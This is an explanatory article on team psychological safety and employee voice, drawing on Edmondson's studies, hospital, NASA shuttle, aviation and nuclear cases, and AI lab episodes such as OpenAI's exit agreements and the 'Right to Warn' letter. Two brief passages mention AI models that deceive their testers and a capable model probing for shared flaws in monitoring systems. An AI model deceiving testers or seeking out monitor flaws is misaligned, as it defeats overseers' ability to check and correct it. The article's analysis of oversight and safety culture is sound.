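# Psychological safety and speaking up about risk inside AI labs

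## What team psychological safety is and how well it is supported

Psychological safety is the shared belief among a team's members that they can take interpersonal risks with one another, such as admitting an error, asking a basic question or disagreeing with the person in charge. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis wrote in 1965 about the psychological safety people need before they will change how they work, and William Kahn treated it in 1990 as something an individual feels in a job. In 1999 Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, defined it as a property of teams, and her definition and questionnaire became the standard ones.

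Since 2024, psychological safety has come up in debates about AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their staff are often the first to see that a model behaves dangerously or that someone skipped a test before a release. Outsiders may find out much later or never. Much therefore depends on whether staff speak up. The literature calls this voice, which means raising a problem, concern or idea at work with someone who could act on it. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern from such a person. Most of the evidence on psychological safety comes from hospital wards, factories and ordinary offices, and it is much stronger on some points than others.

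### What the term covers

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, described the belief as mostly tacit. People form it by watching what happens to the first colleague who admits a mistake. Members of a team see the same incidents and answer to the same leader, so their conclusions tend to converge. This allows researchers to treat psychological safety as a property of the team and not just of an individual.

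Psychological safety is closely related to trust, which researchers usually define as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another person does. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) explain that someone who trusts a colleague gives them the benefit of the doubt, while someone who feels psychologically safe expects to receive it. The two are harder to separate in practice, and Edmondson conceded that her 1999 data could not do so conclusively.

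Cohesion is easier to tell apart from psychological safety because it can discourage people from speaking up. Members of a close-knit group may stop challenging each other because they value the group, which the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. If the members of an AI team are friends and believe in the same mission, it could still be hard for one of them to say that the launch should wait.

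Nor does the concept mean niceness or low standards. Edmondson's original paper already ruled out permissiveness and constant good cheer. Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025), in *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, returned to the point for managers, adding that the term promises neither job security nor getting one's way. A leader can listen to an objection and overrule it. Niceness, on their account, is often a polite name for withholding disagreement. (Both writers disclose paid consulting for Google, and Edmondson for Microsoft as well, according to Psych Safety's summary of the article; Psych Safety is a website for practitioners that promotes the concept.)

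### The furniture company study

Edmondson tested her ideas at an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. The teams ranged from production line groups to management and product development, and 427 people from 51 of them filled in her survey. Her work on nurses and drug errors was a separate, earlier project.

Seven of the survey's statements make up the psychological safety scale, including "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help". Respondents rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Edmondson reversed the scores of the negative statements and averaged members' answers to get a team's score. Members of the same team tended to agree. Roughly 39% of the variation in individual answers was between teams,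 compared with 3% for a trait like personal motivation, which teammates would not be expected to share.

She also collected outside ratings of how each team learned and how well it performed, from two or three managers who received its work. In all, 135 managers replied.

In Edmondson's model, a leader who coaches and a supportive context both contribute to a team's psychological safety. A supportive context is one in which the team gets the information, resources and rewards it needs. Safety makes learning behaviour more likely, which is her term for what a team does to find and correct problems, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and experimenting. Learning behaviour then improves performance.

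The first link was only partly supported. Context support was clearly associated with higher psychological safety. The association with leader coaching fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). The three statements that measured coaching were mostly about whether the leader was around and available, so a manager can learn little from them about what to do when someone brings bad news.

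The theory centers on the link from safety to learning. Someone who has spotted an error weighs the benefit of raising it against the risk of looking incompetent, and the smaller the risk, the more the benefit counts. When members rated their own team's learning, psychological safety explained about 63% of the variance between teams. When outside managers rated it, the share was about 35%. Part of the gap probably arises because contented employees may give high marks to every question on a survey. The outside managers did not share that mood, but they also saw less of what went on inside the team. The true figure may well lie between the two, and even 35% is a lot for a seven-item questionnaire to explain.

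For the last link, Edmondson used the outsiders' ratings of performance. On its own, one extra point of psychological safety went with about .67 of a point of performance on a seven-point scale. When she added learning behaviour to the calculation, the figure for safety fell to .25 and was no longer significant (p = .42, meaning that chance alone would often produce a figure that large). Learning behaviour stayed significant at .60. Feeling safe therefore seems to help a team's results because of what the team then does, so a team that feels safe but never discusses its errors should gain little. The result doesn't prove that the direct effect is zero, because 51 teams are too few to estimate an effect of that size precisely.

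Edmondson's interviews suggest what the scores mean in practice. Members of a team that stained furniture parts recalled that when someone complained about drips, they used to look for faults in that person's work. Now, they said, they thanked the person and fixed the drips. A member of a team that produced brochures said its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". That team scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while two others with the same task and similar support scored 5.0 and 5.9.

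She had also expected people to speak up if they believed both that the team would not reject them and that it could do something useful with what they said. Once safety was in the model, confidence in the team's ability did not improve the prediction of self-rated learning, though it did improve the prediction when outsiders rated the learning. Her questions about confidence covered whether the team could reach its goals, not whether someone higher up would listen, so this result does not show that futility, the expectation that speaking up will change nothing, is unimportant.

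All of this evidence comes from one company at one point in time, and Edmondson said it could not show cause and effect. Feeling safe may help a team do well, or the team may feel safe because it is already doing well.

### Why a better team may report more errors

Edmondson's hospital project dates from the early 1990s. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of the paper she published in 1996, describes the design. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, visits and confidential reports from staff. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their nurse manager and their unit. She expected the well-led units to have fewer errors, and the result surprised her.

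The units with better-rated nurse managers had more detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and correlated .74 with how highly staff rated their manager's coaching (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Her explanation was that an error is detected only if somebody is willing to reveal it. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and that ranking was close to the order of the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

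Errors known only because someone volunteered them correlated .79 with coaching. For errors also found in chart review, which depends less on a nurse's willingness to talk, the correlation was .31 and not significant. We would expect this pattern if good leadership changed how many mistakes were reported, not how many were made. But the study covered only eight units, and it does not show that open units were safer for patients. Edmondson wrote that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

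Suppose two teams at an AI lab each keep a log of their own mistakes, such as running a safety test on the wrong version of a model.

| Invented figures, one month | Mistakes made | Share reported | Mistakes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Team B | 40 | 20% | 8 |

Team B makes twice as many mistakes as the other team, but an executive who sees only the last column will conclude that it is twice as careful. If Team B then gets a better leader, and its mistakes fall to 30 and its members report 60% of them, the log will rise from 8 entries to 18, and the new leader will appear to have made things worse.

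An incident count therefore cannot rank teams or companies unless one also knows something about what share of incidents people report. The remedy is a second source that does not depend on people's willingness to report, as chart review did in the hospitals. At a lab, this could be automatic records or an audit of a random sample of tests. A bonus for low counts would be a bad idea, since the easiest way to earn it is to stop reporting. A high count does not prove that a team is open, either. Team A could have 16 entries because it reports nearly all its mistakes, or because it makes 160 and reports a tenth of them.

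### What later studies add

Many later studies have measured psychological safety, mostly with Edmondson's scale or a version of it. Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Across teams, psychological safety correlated .52 with learning behaviour and .29 with task performance, after a correction for imprecise questionnaires. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 27% for learning behaviour and 8% for task performance. This fits the 1999 model, in which psychological safety is linked more strongly to learning than to results. The correlation with voice was .31, based on eight samples of individual employees, which leaves about 90% of the variation in speaking up unexplained.

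These averages somewhat overstate the strength of the relationships. Only 13% of the correlations used measures from different sources, such as safety ratings from an employee and performance ratings from a supervisor. In the rest, the same people supplied both. At the individual level, the correlation with performance was .40 when someone rated the performance and .07 when researchers used an objective measure such as course results, although the same comparison across teams showed no significant difference. Published studies also found stronger links with individual performance than unpublished ones did (.54 against .19), which suggests that weak results tend to go unpublished. Frazier and colleagues still concluded that the relationships are not mere artefacts, because moderate correlations remained when researchers took the measures from different people at different times.

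A field experiment has tested whether a company can raise psychological safety on purpose, which correlations cannot show. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly assigned about 1,000 teams at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz business to three groups. Managers in one group received emails and a one-page guide urging them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as a person. Managers in the second group received the same encouragement to hold meetings, but their guide was about removing obstacles to the work. The control group heard only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

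After six weeks the researchers had usable answers from 508 teams. They measured psychological safety with two survey questions on a scale of 0 to 100. It rose 1.82 points more in the group that talked about personal needs than in the control group, which had started at 82.85. The effect is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but the intervention was also small, since managers could ignore the emails and some presumably did. Among the teams that started in the lowest third, the gain was 4.36 points. Meetings about tasks produced no clear change on average.

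The experiment's second result is more directly relevant to warnings about danger. The company also asked employees about the whole organisation, using the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". Employees' answers to this question did not change, although they felt a little safer with their immediate colleagues.

The experiment tested a way to raise psychological safety, not whether higher safety makes teams perform better. Castro and colleagues report in the abstract of a 2025 revision that safer teams at the company were also more innovative, more stable and better performers, but this is again a correlation.

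The best-known evidence, Google's Project Aristotle, is also the hardest to check. Google studied 180 of its own teams, and ScienceForWork's *Psychological Safety* credits the project with bringing the concept into the mainstream. Psychological safety stood out among the factors that separated Google's strong teams from its weak ones. Science of People's *Psychological Safety at Work*, an otherwise enthusiastic commercial blog post, rightly cautions that this is a correlation from one company. Google presented the findings as advice for managers and did not release the team-level data, so outsiders cannot work out how large the effect was. The project adds little to the evidence from published studies.

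### Whether a team can have too much

*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) argues that very high levels of psychological safety can harm the performance of routine tasks, and that collective accountability, a shared sense of responsibility for the group's results, can reduce this effect. Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, gave two reasons for the harm in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*. People who feel extremely safe may think poor work has no consequences, and they may focus on the few creative parts of a job and neglect the rest. Some routine work, such as giving hospital patients their medicines, should not be improvised.

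The evidence that performance declines at very high levels of safety comes from five studies, including appraisals of 301 nurses and records from a retail chain covering 800 store-years. Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* criticizes the statistics. If performance rises with safety and then falls, the squared term in a regression should be negative, but it was positive for six of the seven outcomes. In the three studies where the start of the decline can be estimated, it is at or above the 97th percentile of safety, where there are very few people to measure, and the paper reporting the studies gives no margin of error.

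Psych Safety has a stake in the answer and has opposed the paper since 2023, but its objections concern numbers that any reader of the paper can check. It concludes only that the studies neither establish a decline nor rule one out. The retail study is the hardest for enthusiasts to dismiss, because its outcomes came from secret shoppers and sales figures rather than people's opinions of their colleagues. In stores with little accountability, more psychological safety was associated with worse service and lower productivity.

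Edmondson and Kerrissey reject the idea of a trade-off. In a passage that Patient Safety Learning reproduces, they write that in uncertain conditions "superb performance requires a commitment to both high standards and psychological safety". Edmondson's earlier *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal “Anything Goes”* makes the same case with a two-by-two grid, in which the best quadrant is the one where people are not afraid of difficult conversations. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks psychological safety means going easy on people, but it does not fully address the empirical worry that teams near the top of the scale might relax their standards in practice.

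The dispute matters less for an AI lab than it seems. Some safety work there is routine, like running a fixed list of tests before a release, and a team doing such work could conceivably get too comfortable. But Cappelli agrees that fear of ridicule hurts performance even in routine jobs. The dispute is about the top few per cent of the psychological safety scale, and an engineer who is afraid to report a failed test would score far below that.

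### What the scale leaves out

A more serious difficulty in applying this research to AI labs is that all seven of Edmondson's statements are about the team, such as whether its members hold mistakes against each other, reject people for being different, or help when asked. The risks they cover are embarrassment and blame among people who work side by side. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences she saw in the hospitals were features of small groups, typically of four to twenty people, not of the whole organisation's culture. *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers know little about how psychological safety works across a whole organisation.

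A warning about a dangerous model usually has to go beyond the team, because executives are the people who can delay a release. An employee who presses them may worry about being fired, or about an exit contract that puts shares already earned at risk. The scale covers neither concern. It also doesn't measure whether executives act on what they hear, though an employee who expects them to do nothing may stay quiet without being afraid of anyone. An engineer could give her team full marks on all seven statements because her colleagues welcome bad news, and still have good reason not to take it to executives.

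## Where warnings are lost between an employee and a decision

An employee's warning has to get through five steps before it can change what a company does. Someone notices a problem, decides to speak, and finds a manager who takes it seriously. The manager passes it up, and an executive weighs it against the schedule. If 80% of serious concerns got through each step (an invented figure), about 33% would get through all five. If every employee who noticed a problem spoke up, that would rise only to 41%. Psychological safety mainly affects the decision to speak, so a company can improve it a good deal and still lose most of its warnings.

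### Noticing a problem

In *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, a randomised trial in Boston, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) put 71 practising anaesthesiologists through a simulated scenario in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them something to challenge. Among the hurdles to speaking up that the doctors mentioned most, uncertainty about the issue came first and expected repercussions came fifth.

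Uncertainty is probably worse at an AI lab. A strange test result may be due to a dangerous ability, a bug in the test, or chance. The engineer who sees it may not know that another team has just switched off a safeguard. If she decides it is probably a bug, she has no concern to withhold, so she isn't keeping silent in the usual sense. A friendlier team would help her only by making it easier to ask a colleague to look at the result.

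### Fear, futility and untested beliefs

Employees who do have a concern often stay silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Of these, 34 (85%) remembered feeling unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and 26 of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. The 85% is not an estimate of how many employees are habitually silent, because the interviewees were all part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up, and a single occasion was enough to count.

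Of the employees interviewed, 30% stayed silent because they feared a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or promotion. Another reason, given by 25%, was that speaking up would be futile. Fear and futility call for different remedies, because a promise not to punish anyone doesn't help an employee who expects nothing to change.

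Some researchers rank futility as the main reason employees stay silent. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes researchers who report that, in the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile and 20% because they feared personal consequences. The analysis covered 439 full-time workers, according to BusinessDay. But the ranking depends on whether different fears are counted together. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, more people mentioned futility than fear of punishment, but futility would rank lower if everyone who mentioned any of the three fears were counted as one group.

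*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) offers the best evidence on how the two reasons work. Voice and silence are opposites for a single concern, but over several months an employee may raise a dozen concerns and keep quiet about three others. Across 162 papers, the two correlated at only −.15. Psych Safety reports that perceived impact, the belief that speaking up can change something, accounted for 67% of the variation in voice that the researchers' model explained, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, perceived impact accounted for 11% and psychological safety for 85%. A six-month survey of employees produced the same pattern.

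This may be one reason why Frazier and colleagues found only a modest correlation between psychological safety and voice. It also means that a lab whose staff regularly report bugs may still employ people who are withholding the one concern that would delay a release. The finding that fear better predicts how much a person withholds overall doesn't fit neatly with the interviews, in which a quarter of people gave futility as a reason for silence. Perhaps futility explains silence in some particular cases. A lab would need to address both fear and futility, by protecting people who speak up and letting them see what happened to earlier warnings.

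People also stay quiet because of rules they have never checked. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, to identify beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. *Implicit voice theories* (From the pages, 2012) lists the five beliefs: the boss will feel personally criticised, one needs solid data or a solution first, one should not go over the boss's head, one should not embarrass the boss, and speaking up hurts one's career. Employees can hold these beliefs without feeling afraid. The researchers write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

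An employee who follows one of these rules never finds out how the boss would have reacted, and so keeps following it. A pleasant new manager may not change that. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, measured the beliefs in four organisations and found that they did not cluster by team, whereas Edmondson's psychological safety scores clearly did. The rule that you need solid data before speaking up seems the most harmful one for an AI lab, because early evidence that a new model is dangerous will often be limited.

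### Getting past the first manager

Nurses and pharmacists at a New Jersey hospital strongly warned a cardiologist that a heart drug was dangerous for a particular patient. The cardiologist insisted on it, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers blamed the lack of a clear way for nurses to take their concern to someone else in time. The hospital therefore drew up a list of people to call.

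In a survey of the nursing staff, 89 of 128 respondents had at some point worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. Of those, 48 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that clinician and their own supervisor. Even after a year of the new system and several training sessions, nearly half of respondents were unsure how to use it, and the copies on the walls left out the phone numbers. Only about 9% of the staff replied, so the percentages are rough.

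Managers may also fail to pass a warning on. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken trace silence in organisations partly to top managers' fear of negative feedback. Milliken and colleagues cite older experiments and surveys in which subordinates toned down bad news for their superiors. Since every manager below the chief executive is somebody's subordinate, a warning can get a little milder at each level.

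The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented example. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers could not tell from the launch film how bad the damage was, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images, made through different managers and outside the official route. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who needed the pictures, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage, and she cancelled the request. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

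Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command, which reflects one of Detert and Edmondson's five beliefs. He might have sent it in a safer climate, but he had already asked for the images once, and the board found a deeper problem. Managers expected the engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe, and the engineers needed the images to do so. Ham also thought that the crew could do nothing about a damaged wing. The board later concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew if it had known about the damage early enough.

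### Challenger and the launch date

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, and the forecast was far colder. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed their data and asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the line to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, and then four managers decided without them to approve the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that the officials with the final say had never heard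 about the engineers' objection.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage, a process she called the normalization of deviance. She rejected the more obvious explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers had not expected the damage when they first found it after a flight, but they studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. After the next flight returned safely, a little damage seemed normal, and somewhat worse damage looked like a small step. Nobody thought they were breaking a rule. Pressure to launch had shaped what everyone saw as reasonable well before the decision to launch Challenger, and the division of work among offices and companies kept most people from seeing the whole history.

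In Vaughan's account, NASA's respect for hard data also worked against the engineers. They strongly suspected that cold made the seals leak, but their charts didn't prove it, and hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a 75°F launch.

At the end of the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. With more psychological safety, someone might have answered, or might earlier have asked about the flights with no O-ring damage, which the engineers' charts left out. Nearly all of those flights were in warm weather, so including them would have made the effect of cold much clearer. But Boisjoly and Thompson had already spoken as forcefully as they could. More psychological safety would not have given them the authority to stop the launch, changed the standard of proof, or undone their own colleagues' years of signing off on damaged seals. An AI lab could come to accept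 a known problem in the same way if it released a model that sometimes deceives its testers because the last model did so too and nothing terrible happened.

### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978, the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew mentioned the falling fuel but never pressed him on it. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Accidents like this led airlines to adopt crew resource management, which *Improved team performance and decreased operating room delays* describes as a technique based on situational awareness, assertive communication and an understanding of human factors. The training teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to repeat a challenge the captain has dismissed.

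*Team Training in the Skies* (2001), by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, reviewed 58 accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. This is hard to establish because accidents are very rare and airlines changed many other things over the same decades.

Hospitals borrowed the idea and added a set of increasingly strong phrases. *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes* lists the usual three: "I am concerned", "I feel uncomfortable" and "it is not safe". The course it describes also teaches five steps: get the person's attention, express concern, state the problem, propose an action and reach a decision. The phrases help because a polite hint may not show the listener how worried the speaker is.

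Training hospital staff to speak up has had mixed results. In the Boston trial, half of the anaesthesiologists took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation and the rest took it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference to what they did in the simulation. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 healthcare programmes. Some worked, including one in which nurses watched videos of senior staff asking them to speak up and then drew up action plans. Others changed attitudes but not behaviour, or changed nothing, and few studies had an objective measure.

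The strongest evidence that such training can save lives comes from US veterans' hospitals. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical mortality* (Neily, Mills and Young-Xu, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with 34 that had not yet. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. The study sampled 182,409 procedures, according to Cardiovascular Business. But it was not randomised, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from people speaking up.

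Cockpits and operating theatres have advantages that AI labs lack. A pilot and co-pilot look at the same fuel gauge and will know within minutes who was right, and the co-pilot sits next to the person who can act. At a lab, two competent researchers may disagree for months about whether a result is dangerous, and the executive who sets the release date may never meet either of them. Telling that executive "it is not safe" will achieve little unless the company has already agreed how to respond. For example, it could require the person in charge of a release to give a written answer before launch to anyone who uses that phrase about it.

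An agreed threshold doesn't guarantee action either. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the plane's speed or path is outside set limits at a certain height. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, has estimated that crews abandon only about 3% of the landings they should. A threshold gives a junior pilot a firm rule to cite, but someone still has to enforce it.

### The nuclear model and Robinson's proposal

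Nuclear operators have gone furthest in building such enforcement. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term "safety culture" to describe the priority that an organisation's members, including its leaders, give to safety in practice. Many American plants also run an employee-concern programme. An employee who distrusts her supervisor, or has raised a concern with him without success, can take it to an office outside the chain of command. The office can keep her name confidential, arrange an independent investigation and tell her the result. Employees have less to fear when their names are kept confidential, and they are less likely to feel that speaking up is futile when they hear the result. Operating licences also require staff to shut the reactor down if certain safety equipment stops working and they cannot repair it within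 a set time.

The evidence is indirect because regulators can hardly assign plants at random to go without a concerns programme. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at nearly all US plants and reported in 2014 that better safety culture correlated with better safety performance, but good performance may also make staff think well of their plant. Failures provide some evidence too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The operator investigated and blamed a focus on production.

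A concerns programme also needs the backing of someone who can stop work. In 1996, after years of complaints that managers at Connecticut's Millstone plant punished people who raised concerns, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to bring in outside overseers. All three reactors were shut down at the time, and none restarted until 1998. AI labs could easily set up a similar office for concerns, but it would have much less leverage if it answered only to the chief executive.

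When David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in October 2026, he argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026), so that a single human mistake could not lead to disaster. He thought AI companies could learn this from others: "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, 2026).

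OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Constantin notes that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's safety tests. So a lab can set a threshold and obey it, but OpenAI chose those tests itself, and an employee may be worried about a risk the tests don't measure.

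The most serious objection to Robinson's analogy is that nuclear engineers know what they are guarding against. They can list the ways a reactor fails, estimate how often each will happen and add backups. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100 uses, both will fail together only once in 10,000. AI developers have no comparable list, and their safeguards may not be independent. Suppose two monitoring systems each miss one dangerous action in 100, and half of those misses come from a flaw they share. Both will miss the same action about once in 200 times, so the second system adds far less protection than an independent one would. A capable model might also look for such flaws. On this view, slow planning cannot anticipate failures that nobody has imagined, so developers have to find them by using the systems.

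This is a good argument against expecting nuclear-style reliability from extra layers of protection, but it is less convincing as a defence of speed. Trial and error works well when the errors are small and reversible, and Robinson complains that they are getting bigger. The organisational parts of the nuclear model also don't depend on a complete list of failures. A lab can ask those who want a release to show that it is safe, instead of asking doubters to show that it is dangerous. It can also tell other companies about its accidents, as nuclear operators have done through a shared institute since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. OpenAI says it is working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

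## What happened when AI company staff spoke up

An employee whose company ignores a danger can leave, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives arguing a chance to work. Managers listen more closely to someone who might leave, but when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

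Hirschman also saw that some people cannot fully leave. Parents who move a child out of a bad public school still live in a town where that school educates other children. Likewise, a researcher who quits an AI lab because its models might kill people is no safer afterwards. A researcher with that worry may stay to keep some influence, or leave and criticise the company from outside. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers could make such criticism very expensive.

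### OpenAI's exit papers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival lab.

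He was one of many who left. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months. That is a critic's estimate, and people change jobs for many reasons. But the departures look much like the loss Hirschman worried about, since these employees were the most likely to object to a risky release.

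Few employees who had left OpenAI earlier had criticised it in public. The journalist Kelsey Piper found a reason in reporting for Vox, which Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarises. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. If they didn't sign within 60 days, they could lose their vested equity, the shares or rights to shares they had already earned. OpenAI also decided who could take part in the occasional sales of its shares, so a former employee might keep the equity but be unable to sell it.

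Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal left him free to tell people about the terms, which those who had signed could not do. Before then, an outsider who counted former employees' complaints would have found few and learned very little from the count.

Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and carried his signature. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI may well never have used the clause, but the threat was enough to make people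 sign.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. Of the eleven from OpenAI, all four current employees and two former ones signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

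The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. They would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support "a culture of open criticism", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), while protecting trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

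The last principle drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might later go public. Safety staff would then know less about the products they were supposed to make safe. Going public could also harm outsiders, because the details that prove a model is dangerous may help someone copy or misuse it, and an employee who sees only part of a project may misjudge what is harmless to publish.

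The letter already partly addressed this by making publication a last resort, but it did not settle who decides that the other processes have failed. The principle protects nobody if the company decides, and Achiam's worry is reasonable if that is left to each employee. An independent body that could receive confidential evidence would reduce both problems, so the second principle is more important than it looks. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate was crucial. In July, a group of senators noted in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether OpenAI followed such rules itself.

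### Dismissals with disputed reasons

Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she says Google fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her own work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files and other employees' private data out of its systems.

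Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published conversations with the company's LaMDA chatbot in 2022 and argued that it was sentient. Google called the claim wholly unfounded and fired him for breaking its data security rules.

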